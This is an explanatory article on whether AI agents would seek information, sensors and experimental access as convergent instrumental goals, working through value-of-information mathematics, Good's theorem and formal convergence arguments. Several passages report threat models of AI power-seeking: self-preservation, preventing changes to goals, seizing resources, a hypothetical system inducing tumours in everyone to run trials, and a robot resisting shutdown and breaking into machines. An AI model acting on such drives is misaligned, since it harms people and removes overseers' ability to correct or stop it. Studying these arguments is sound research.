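# Information gathering, sensors and experimental access as convergent instrumental goals

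## Instrumental goals and two kinds of limited decision

An agent, here, is a system that has goals, holds beliefs about the world and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. It values a final goal for its own sake, and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For example, few people want money for its own sake, but people who want very different lives all have reason to want some. Writers on artificial intelligence call the same pattern in machines "instrumental convergence". On this view, AI agents with very different final goals would find many of the same instrumental goals useful, so someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goal could still predict part of its behaviour.

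The usual examples of convergent instrumental goals are survival and resources such as computing power. Information gets less attention, but an agent can lack facts as easily as processors. It would then have reason to want observation channels, meaning any route by which facts reach it, such as a camera, a database or a person who answers questions. It might also want actuators, the means of changing the world, such as a robot arm or a software tool. With both, it could have experimental access, the ability to make chosen changes and observe what follows.

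### The convergence thesis and the place of information in it

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This makes some of their behavior predictable even though their final goals could vary so widely.

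*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that some things are useful for most goals ("Goal Realization") from the claim that most agents will pursue them ("Goal Pursuit"). The second does not follow from the first. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. A third, stronger claim is that agents would pursue these things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The first claim is easy to believe for information. It is harder to determine what an agent would be willing to do or give up to find something out.

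Bostrom sorted the convergent goals into five categories. One is self-preservation, since an agent that still exists next year can work toward its goal then. Another is goal-content integrity, which means preventing changes to one's final goals, because a later self with different goals would pursue those instead. Cognitive enhancement means reasoning better, and technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. The last is resource acquisition, which means obtaining matter, energy, space and time, all of which mature technology could convert to almost any use.

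Bostrom does not give information its own category. He writes in one sentence, under cognitive enhancement, that agents will, for similar reasons, tend to value many kinds of information. A footnote defines the value of information as the expected value of deciding optimally with it minus the expected value of deciding optimally without it. Most of the text that follows is about exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. Learning takes time, effort and storage, and some agents might have final goals that include not knowing certain things. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, permanently attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain.

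Information gathering appears once more, in a footnote on resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as it has nothing better to do. Since the agent gathers matter and energy in order to observe, the example could equally have illustrated a sixth category.

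The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) gave an earlier list in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008. Its "drives" are tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. Such a system will model its own operation, improve itself, clarify its goals and express them as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and behave more and more like the rational agent of economics. It will protect the utility function, the systems that measure utility, and itself. It will also acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the argument, listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Neither list includes new observations. The drive to protect the systems that measure utility is the closest, but it covers only instruments the agent already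 has.

More recent writers do name information as an instrumental goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists it with resources, cognitive self-enhancement and keeping one's options open, and treats all of these as ways of gaining power. In this sense of power, claiming that AI agents will seek power partly means claiming that they will seek information.

People may think first of computing power partly because of the standard examples. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Such a proof does not depend on any undiscovered fact about the physical world, so Minsky's machine would have no direct use for a telescope. Starting from this example will naturally lead to the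 conclusion that an AI would seek processors.

### Missing thought and missing facts

Choosing a chess move is a computation-limited decision, meaning that more thought would improve it even if the agent learned no new facts. Both players know the rules, the position, whose turn it is and the relevant history, such as whether a king has already moved. They may still miss the best move because there are too many continuations to consider. A standard estimate of the number of possible games is 10^120, far more than any computer could search. A faster computer or a better search method would help, but a camera above the board would not. Computation no longer limits the choice in positions with seven pieces or fewer, because programmers have worked out the result of perfect play from each one and stored the answers in tables.

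Suppose an agent must decide whether to treat a tumour with a chemical compound that nobody has ever given to a living thing. The right choice depends on what the compound does in the body, and no paper, database or laboratory notebook contains that information. Doubling the agent's processors would only let it reread the same papers in half the time. The decision is information-limited, meaning that more facts about the world would improve it but more thought about the facts already available would not. This example assumes that existing knowledge of chemistry and physiology leaves the compound's effect open. If it does not, a good enough calculation could replace testing the compound, and the decision would be computation-limited.

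In a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad quotes, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the entire biomedical literature and thought of millions of promising, untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad rightly treats the story as an illustration of a badly specified goal, but the harm comes from the experiment, not from the reading and thinking that preceded it.

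Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would take its instructions so literally, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected the plan on moral grounds when presented with it. One chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would act. The objection also applies only to what the system would be willing to do to get its data. A scrupulous system would need the trials just as much, and would have to run them slowly.

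Many decisions are limited by both reasoning and evidence. Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that a massive body such as the Sun bends passing light. Deriving that prediction took thought, but testing it required observations of the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, which two expeditions associated with the astronomer Arthur Eddington made. The result surprised physicists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses it as the opening example of evidence that ought to raise confidence in a theory. A physicist deciding beforehand whether to rely on the theory needed the derivation to know what to look for, and then had to wait for the eclipse, which further derivation could not have made come sooner.

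The two limits apply to individual decisions, and an agent with a single final goal will face both kinds. Bostrom gives two examples of final goals that each seem to involve only one kind. An agent can derive the decimals of pi from the definition of pi, but to find the number of grains of sand on Boracay, something has to go and count them. Yet Bostrom expects even the pi-calculator to seek physical resources and remove threats to itself, and for that it must know where the energy is and who could switch it off. The chess-playing robot in Omohundro's talk also faces both kinds of decision. It needs only a view of the board to choose its next move, but it needs many facts about the world beyond the board to resist shutdown and break into other machines, which Omohundro predicts it will attempt.

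### Beliefs, bits and rewards

Decision theorists and computer scientists use a few standard concepts to say how much a missing fact matters. The first is probability, the strength of an agent's belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Betting gives this number a meaning, because an agent who believes a claim to degree 0.75 should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. An agent's degrees of belief must also be consistent with each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes a claim to degree 0.75 and its denial to degree 0.30. They therefore pay $105 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $100, and lose $5 whether or not the claim is true.

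An agent updates these numbers on new evidence by setting every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.2 to the new compound working, in which case an animal test is certain to show tumours shrinking. It gives 0.2 to the compound being useless but the test showing shrinkage by chance, and 0.6 to the compound being useless and the test showing no shrinkage. The agent runs the test and the tumours shrink. This excludes the third possibility, so its probability falls to zero and the other two rise to 0.5 each. The agent's probability that the compound works has therefore risen from 0.2 to 0.5.

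Beliefs alone do not settle what to do. Expected utility theory adds a number for how much the agent prefers each outcome, its utility, and tells the agent to choose the act with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without it is worth 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality,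 though one with unresolved problems involving risk aversion and imprecise probabilities, among others. Tarsney relies on the theory but concedes that it is a substantive assumption about AI agents.

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. When the agent gave the compound a 0.2 chance of working, its entropy on that question was 0.72 bits. The encouraging test raised the chance to 0.5 and the entropy to a full bit, so the agent became less certain. A discouraging test would have reduced the entropy to zero. Since the test had a 0.4 chance of being encouraging and a 0.6 chance of being discouraging, the expected entropy afterwards was 0.4 bits, a reduction of 0.32 bits. This expected reduction is the mutual information between the test result and the fact in question. It is never negative, even though a single result can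 increase uncertainty. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty that an observation brings, and it can be measured in bits whether or not any decision depends on it. Hearing how a coin landed in another city would give the agent one bit, about three times the expected gain from the drug test, but no reason to act differently.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by reward. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Spending two extra steps looking around before collecting the reward therefore lowers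 its value at the start by about 0.02.

Both kinds of limit appear in one of the field's basic models, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent never sees the full state of its surroundings. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, and the same view of a door may fit many locations, each calling for a different move. The agent can keep a probability for every place it might be and, if it knows how the maze works, can in principle calculate the best policy. Murphy calls that calculation "wildly intractable". If a sensor showed the agent exactly where it was, the problem would become an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve when the maze is small. A better sensor can therefore save computation as well as supply facts, while a faster processor helps the agent make better use of a poor sensor. An agent that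 cannot get both has to decide when to seek sensors, laboratories and data before more computing power.

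## What an observation is worth, and when it is worth nothing

The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding after an observation minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. It is in the same units as the agent's other payoffs, so the agent can compare it with the price of a sensor or an experiment, or with what the same effort would gain elsewhere.

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, explained the calculation in 1966 with an example. A construction company is bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest competing bid. If the company knew that bid, it could bid just below it when doing so would cover its costs, and otherwise stay out. Without the information, it has to choose a bid knowing that a lower one is more likely to win but would earn less profit. The most the company should pay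 the spy is the difference between its expected profit with the information and without it. Because the spy is certain to be right, this difference is the value of perfect information. An expert who could only estimate the rival bid would supply imperfect information, whose value falls towards zero as the expert's errors grow. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already worked out the value of imperfect information from statistical samples in a 1961 textbook.

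### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between an oil well, A, that pays 0.5 for certain, and an undrilled site, B, that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If it has to choose now, it takes A, because B's expected payoff is only 0.4. With perfect information, it takes B in the 40% of cases where B would pay and A in the rest, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and no survey of the site can be worth more.

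Now suppose the agent can run a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not B would pay. A positive result has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. It raises the probability that B pays to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, so the agent takes B. A negative result lowers that probability to about 0.14, so the agent stays with A. The expected payoff with the test is 0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.60, so the test is worth 0.10.

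A second, independent test of the same kind adds only 0.016. If the first result was negative, the second test is useless, because even a positive result would only bring the probability back to 0.4, where it began. If the first result was positive, a negative result also brings the probability back to 0.4, but now the agent switches from B to A. A positive result followed by a negative one has probability 0.16, and the switch gains 0.1.

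A third test adds 0.032, twice as much as the second. It can change the choice only when the first two results disagree, which has probability 0.32. In that case the agent is back at its starting probability of 0.4, where one test is worth 0.10, so the third test adds 0.32 × 0.10 = 0.032.

| Observation | Expected information gain (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One test, right 55% of the time | 0.007 | 0 |
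| One test, right 80% of the time | 0.27 | 0.100 |
| Two such tests | 0.45 | 0.116 |
| Three such tests | 0.57 | 0.148 |
| Perfect information | 0.97 | 0.200 |

Each extra test provides fewer bits of information, but the value of successive tests falls and then rises. Researchers often choose experiments by how many bits they expect to gain, and an agent that did so here would miss this pattern. Information is valuable to the agent only if it might change the agent's choice.

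### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The 55% test shows this most clearly. A positive result raises the probability that B pays from 0.40 to 0.45, and a negative one lowers it to 0.35. A remains the better choice either way, so the test is worth nothing. In this example, a test that is right with probability q is worth 0.5q − 0.3 if q is above 0.6, and nothing otherwise. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* describes more generally how the value of processing information can rise in straight segments, with kinks where a result starts to change the action.

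Two 55% tests are also worthless, because two positive results raise the probability only to 0.499. Three together are worth about 0.006, but an agent that judged each test on its own would never run any of them.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general version of this point in 1984. They showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the agent has none. If information is useful at all, it must then have increasing returns over some range. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives a simple reason for cases with a finite number of options. Each option is best over a range of beliefs, so if the agent's belief lies well inside one of these ranges, a small change in belief will not change which option is best.

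The result also covers agents that can adjust their choices smoothly, such as a firm setting a price. A faint signal moves the price only a little, and a small move away from what was already the best guess gains almost nothing. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, give the conditions. The odds of each result must change smoothly as the amount of information grows from zero, and the agent's best choice must not jump at the start. It can jump if two options are exactly tied. Had B's probability of paying been 0.5, even a 51% test would have been worth 0.005, because any evidence would break the tie.

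Chade and Schlee call their conditions strong, but they find increasing returns hard to rule out in any very general model. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte found a condition that concerns only the source of information. If a source meets it, the first small amount of information has no marginal value to any agent, whatever its preferences.

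Chade and Schlee explain that buyers of information will therefore not buy small quantities, and that their demand will jump from nothing to a substantial amount as the price falls. Suppose each 80% test costs 0.02 and the agent has to order all its tests in advance. One test leaves a profit of 0.080, two leave 0.076 and three leave 0.088. An agent that added tests one at a time until the next would lower its profit would stop at one, even though three are more profitable.

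Radner and Stiglitz themselves pointed out that this depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer uses a family of measures that includes the expected fall in entropy, and lets the agent choose the most useful observation of each size. Each added unit of information is then worth no more than the one before, and even the smallest amount is worth something. If an adversary instead chooses the least useful observation of each size, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing.

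Suppose a test is positive in 1.3% of the cases where B would pay, and never when it would not. Like the 55% test, it provides about 0.007 bits. But a positive result makes it certain that B will pay, so the agent switches from A to B and gains 0.5. This happens about once in 190 trials, so the test is worth 0.0026. An agent that can design its own observations can therefore benefit from very little information, while an agent limited to a weak general-purpose sensor may not benefit at all.

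Bits measure the worth of an observation in a betting problem that John Kelly of Bell Labs described in 1956. Kelly's bettor reinvests all winnings, can stake any fraction of them and wants to maximize long-run growth. Side information, such as a tip about a race, raises the best achievable growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, by the mutual information between the tip and the outcome. For even-money bets on a fair coin, the best growth rate without tips is zero. With tips that are right 80% of the time, the bettor should stake 60% of the money each time, and it grows by 0.278 doublings per bet. With tips that are right 55% of the time, the best stake is 10% and the growth is only 0.0072 doublings per bet, but over 1,000 bets this typically multiplies the money about 150 times.

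So a test that is worthless to an agent choosing once between A and B can make someone who bets repeatedly rich. But even for the bettor, a tip only slightly better than chance helps little. A tip that is right 51% of the time has a fifth of the edge of one that is right 55% of the time, but it makes the bettor's wealth grow only a twenty-fifth as fast.

### Good's theorem

In the standard theory, some observations are worthless but none has negative value. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question about why anyone should collect more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points out that Hosiasson had published a version of the argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had one in an unpublished note. Tarsney relies on the theorem in arguing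 that AI agents will seek information and power.

The proof compares two expressions. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act, which it will then be stuck with whatever the observation would have shown. Its expected utility is

max over acts of Σ P(result) × EU(act given result)

An agent that observes first can pick a different act for each result, so it expects

Σ P(result) × [max over acts of EU(act given result)]

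The second expression can never be smaller, because an agent that observes before choosing could ignore the result and do exactly as well as an agent that chose at once. Picking the best act for each result is at least as good as ignoring it, and strictly better if there is some chance of a result that would make the original choice no longer the best.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. Suppose the US government wants to maximise total income after tax. If it can give each state whichever tax regime works best there, it will do at least as well as with one regime for the whole country, because it could always give every state the same one.

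The theorem is about the expected value of observing, so a particular observation can still leave the agent worse off. With the 80% test, the agent has a 0.12 probability of getting a positive result when B yields nothing, which loses it the 0.5 it would have had from A. It has a 0.32 probability of getting a positive result when B yields 1, which gains it 0.5 over A. The value of the test is the expected gain minus the expected loss, 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. Pettigrew (2024) remarks in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that many people find the theorem obvious because they mistakenly assume that true evidence always leads to better choices.

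The proof needs these assumptions:

- Observing costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Observing does not change which acts are available, what each act pays in each state of the world, or how likely each state is.
- The agent has a single exact probability for each state and ranks acts by expected utility.
- The agent knows that it will keep the same goals, update its probabilities in the standard way and then take the act with the highest expected utility.
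- Exactly one of the possible results will occur, and the agent will know which.

Pettigrew shows that the theorem holds even if the agent does not know what decision it will face, provided that it also updates on which decision it turns out to face. This matters for an agent collecting facts for general use, since it will often learn things long before it knows what they are for.

### Exceptions an agent will often meet

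By far the most common reason to refuse information is that gathering it takes time or other resources. This is also the easiest reason to handle, since the agent can subtract the value of those resources from the value of the observation. In Pettigrew's example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella could look out of the window, check a weather app, do both, or forget the weather and make a sandwich. Checking the weather takes time they could spend making the sandwich. An agent with many better things to do will leave much useful information uncollected.

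Storing knowledge and maintaining the equipment to process it can also use up resources. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after settling on a rock. By then it has few choices left that new facts could improve, so that part of its brain is worth more as food. An agent with a simple goal might similarly discard its knowledge and processing equipment after its last important decision.

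Bostrom's agent with a reliable adviser is different, because it still has decisions to make. If the adviser always recommends the best act, nothing the agent could learn for itself would change what it does, so that knowledge is worth nothing to it. But the agent still uses information through the adviser. It has reason to keep the adviser available and to notice if the advice gets worse, which may require some independent knowledge. The example shows that an agent can do without its own store of facts, but not that it can do without an observation channel.

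Less obviously, information can do harm because of how other people respond to it. Bostrom notes in passing that the standard model assumes that agents are not transparent to one another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that people can be worse off when everyone learns something at once. Suppose a flood is certain to ruin one of two farmers' fields, and each is equally likely to be hit. A dry field yields 100 and a flooded one nothing. The farmers are risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of income. If they agree beforehand to share the harvest, each gets 50 for certain, a utility of about 7.1. But if a perfectly accurate forecast reveals which field will flood before they can sign, the farmer with the safe field has no reason to share. Before hearing the forecast, each farmer's expected utility if it is released is only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so both would prefer that it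 stay secret.

This does not refute Good's theorem, because the forecast removes the option of agreeing to share. The same can happen if only one farmer can look. If the other knows this, they will take any offer to share as a sign that the first farmer's field is the one that will flood, and turn it down. A farmer who could prove that they had not looked would be better off. Insurance, trade and bargaining all have this structure, so an agent that deals with others will regularly meet such cases. It will sometimes have reason to avoid learning a fact, or at least to avoid being seen to know it.

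More public information can also help. *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981) examines markets that let people insure against some risks but not others. With ordinary futures contracts, better information can help or harm people overall. When traders can also buy options, it is almost certain to help.

Information can also spoil something the agent values. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who prefers the novel for its suspense. Reading a free plot summary first would ruin the novel and leave them with the biography. People often face this exception, but it would not arise for an agent that values knowledge and ignorance only as means to other things.

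A more worrying everyday exception comes from taking reports at face value. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will answer "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A listener is offered a gamble that pays 3 if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, the listener expects to lose a third of a unit on average and rightly refuses. Either answer will be true, but a listener who considers only the words will then raise the probability of teal to a half, and so will accept the bad gamble whatever the owner says.

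A listener who knew the owner's rule would understand that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and the problem would disappear. The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its evidence reached it. People who choose what to report rarely disclose their rule, so an agent that relies on advertisements, press releases or an interested party's documents can easily do worse by reading more of them.

### Exceptions that need unusual preferences or circumstances

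The theorem still holds for people with ordinary risk aversion, who care less about each extra pound than about the one before, because this only changes their utilities. It can fail for people whose preferences expected utility theory cannot represent.

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known example in 1953. A person holds one of 100 lottery tickets. In the first choice, they can take £1 million for certain, or a gamble that pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. Many people take the certain million. In the second choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing either way, and the person can take either £1 million on tickets 90 to 100 or £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. Many of the same people choose the chance of £5 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility could have both preferences, because the two choices differ only in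 what tickets 1 to 89 pay.

Suppose the person can find out for free whether their ticket is number 90 or above. If it is, the two choices become identical, each between £1 million for certain and a ten in eleven chance of £5 million. Whichever option the person then prefers, it conflicts with what they wanted beforehand in one of the two choices. If the ticket is below 90, it makes no difference which option they take. In the choice where their preference changes, finding out can therefore only lead them to do what they now want to avoid, so they would pay not to find out.

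Whether this refusal is rational depends on whether the preferences are. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that permits them. The traditional objection is that a bookmaker could keep charging people with such preferences to withhold information from them. Some philosophers reply that no real bookmaker knows people's preferences well enough to do this. Ahmed and Salow report this reply but leave the matter open. Even if the preferences are rational, someone who has them will refuse only observations that split up a decision in this particular way.

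Imprecise probabilities cause similar trouble. An agent may think the chance of an event lies within a range but have no single number for it. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow, choosing the bet with a known chance each time. If they learn that the drawn ball is not yellow, both choices become a choice between red and black, so they cannot keep both preferences. A cautious rule that ranks each option by its lowest possible expected payoff can therefore lead an agent to refuse free evidence. Ahmed and Salow note that a weak version of the theorem may still hold under other theories of imprecise probability.

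In the Allais and Ellsberg cases, the harm comes from the agent's own later choice. Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's principle with one that says an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent need not learn the answer. It could program a computer to place one bet if the ticket is 90 or above and another if it is not. An agent that can bind itself to a plan in this way can't be made worse off, because it can always choose a program that ignores the answer and places the same bet in both cases.

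Ahmed and Salow also give a stranger counterexample, in which the evidence is blurred. A clock has no markings and one hand, which points in one of 60 directions. The agent can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even and pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is. The agent loses, because 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even number, the agent bets on odd and loses again. It can work this out in advance, so it should prefer not to look.

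The case requires an agent that cannot tell exactly what evidence it has. If it could, it would see that only a hand at 53 gives this evidence, and bet accordingly. The agent must also spread its confidence fairly evenly over the three positions, with more than a quarter on each neighbouring position. Ahmed and Salow need only show that such a case is possible, because they are arguing against the claim that the theorem is a platitude. The problem hardly arises for most scientific instruments. A scale displays one number from a fixed list, and the agent knows which number it saw and can learn how often the scale is wrong.

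The last group of exceptions involves someone who predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, and so favours taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory ranks acts only by their effects, and favours taking both, since the money is already in place.

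In Schwarz's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent is offered a look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. Whatever the agent sees, taking both boxes will then be worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so an agent that looks will take both. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. An agent following evidential decision theory should therefore refuse to look. Michael Nielsen proved in 2024 that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory but holds for one family of causal theories, a result that Pettigrew explains. The proof leaves out any evidence that the act of looking itself provides.

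When an agent's decision to look is itself evidence about its situation, causal decision theory can also give it reason to refuse. In another of Schwarz's cases, a predictor has guessed whether the agent will look out of the window to check for rain. If she guessed that it would, she put $1 in a black box. If she guessed that it would not, she put $2 in a white one. Before deciding, the agent thinks the two guesses equally likely, so it values the white box at $1 and the black box at 50 cents. If it does not look, it will take the white box. If it looks, it will become confident that she predicted this and take the black box. It therefore has reason not to look, although the weather has no effect on the payoffs. People seldom face predictors this good, so such cases matter little for them. A program might face them more often, since anyone with a copy of it could run the copy and see whether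 it looks.

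## The argument that most goals favour gathering information

By Good's theorem, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The theorem concerns a single agent with given goals, while the convergence thesis concerns many agents whose goals nobody knows. An argument from one to the other could run like this:

1. Free information never shrinks the set of results that an agent can achieve.
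2. If one option lets an agent achieve everything that another does, an agent with unknown final goals is at least as likely to choose it. If it lets the agent achieve something more as well, the agent is more likely to choose it.
3. So an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to accept free information as to decline it, and more likely if the information lets it achieve something new.
4. Real agents' goals are enough like random ones, and real information is cheap enough, for the same to hold in practice.
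5. So capable agents will tend to seek information.

Tarsney proves versions of the first three steps. Most of the doubt concerns the fourth.

### Agents with random goals

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face, and may include tossing a coin. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a set of probabilities, one for each outcome. From a given point in the tree, the agent can achieve any lottery that one of its strategies would produce.

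The agent maximises expected utility, but nobody knows its utility function, so Tarsney treats the function as a random draw that meets three conditions. The draw does not favour any outcome, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally probable function. It does not rule out any range of utility functions. It has no chance of giving all outcomes the same utility, because an agent indifferent to everything would have no goals. If two options tie, the agent picks one at random.

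Suppose this agent must choose between two branches, and some relation, such as "leaves more options open", ranks one above the other. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher branch as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. This must hold for every random draw that meets the three conditions.

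Tarsney then defines power by comparing sets of lotteries. On the simplest definition, inclusion, a branch gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does, and strictly more if it also offers extra ones. Proposition 1 is that having at least as much power is weakly convergent, and having strictly more is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The weak part holds because extra lotteries cannot make the best one worse. For the strict part, if a lottery is only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar functions, which together have a positive probability. No utility function ranks the smaller set higher, so the larger one is more likely to be chosen.

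A stricter definition, interiority, requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Proposition 2 is that power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Whichever lottery an agent likes best in the smaller set, the larger set contains one that shifts a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. So every agent with any goals prefers the larger set.

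### Which grade free information earns

The first step of the argument is that an agent that accepts information still has every lottery it would have had by declining. As in the proof of Good's theorem, the agent can ignore the information. If it takes the same action whatever the result, it gets the same lottery as if it had taken that action without looking.

This guarantees only weak convergence. Tarsney says that information expands the set of possible lotteries "at minimum" in the weak sense. Convergence is strict if information makes at least one new lottery possible, and absolute only if the new lotteries surround the old ones.

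Learning the result of a coin toss in another city gives an agent no new lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) to choose from, so an agent with randomly chosen goals is as likely to decline the information as to accept it.

The choice between the oil well that pays 0.5 for certain and the undrilled site that pays 1 with probability 0.4 is different. With a free and perfect survey, the agent can drill the site only if it would pay and take the well otherwise. No strategy without the survey gives this lottery, so the survey is strictly convergent. Now suppose the agent's utilities for the three payoffs (0, 0.5 and 1) are random, so it may not want money. It takes the well whatever the survey shows if it likes 0.5 best, and drills whatever the survey shows if it likes 0.5 least. The survey is useful only if the agent ranks 0.5 in the middle, which has probability 1/3, leaving ties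 aside. Otherwise the agent is indifferent to the survey and accepts it with probability 1/2, so its total probability of accepting is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

So most random agents would accept this information, but only a third want it. If accepting it had even a tiny downside, at most a third would still do so. A convergence result stated as "more likely than not" can therefore depend heavily on indifferent agents.

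An example of absolute convergence is an agent facing three unlabelled buttons, each of which produces a different outcome. If the agent doesn't know which button is which, it has only a one-in-three chance of getting any given outcome. If the buttons were labelled, it could get whichever outcome it chose. Every agent that is not indifferent between the outcomes therefore wants the labels, and would accept some risk to get them. Tarsney proves that this willingness to take risks extends to any gain in power that meets the interiority condition.

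How much risk an agent would accept to get information depends on its goals. Suppose fetching the labels might cause a breakdown with a utility of 0. An agent that values the three outcomes at 1, 0 and 0 would accept up to a two-thirds chance of the breakdown, while one that values them at 1, 0.9 and 0.8 would accept no more than a one-in-ten chance. Tarsney leaves such quantities to future work, because calculating them requires a specific distribution of goals.

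The result also applies to cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more from its existing evidence, because Tarsney counts these as a way of acquiring information. The propositions therefore give no reason to expect an agent to want a telescope more than a faster processor.

### When the agent cares about looking itself

The first step works only if the outcomes don't specify whether the agent looked. If they do, looking and not looking lead to different outcomes, and neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that real decisions are like this. Sia, Gallow's superintelligent agent with random desires, might prefer not to know what the future holds, or might want to calculate digits of pi without interruption.

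Gallow therefore gives Sia a separate random desire for each complete way the world might go, including what Sia does. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best, and with four, at least a 12.5% chance.

Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many different worlds is an average over many random desires, so it is probably middling, while an act with one certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad. The best of several acts is therefore more likely to be a predictable one. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. In many simple decisions, Sia also tends to keep its current desires.

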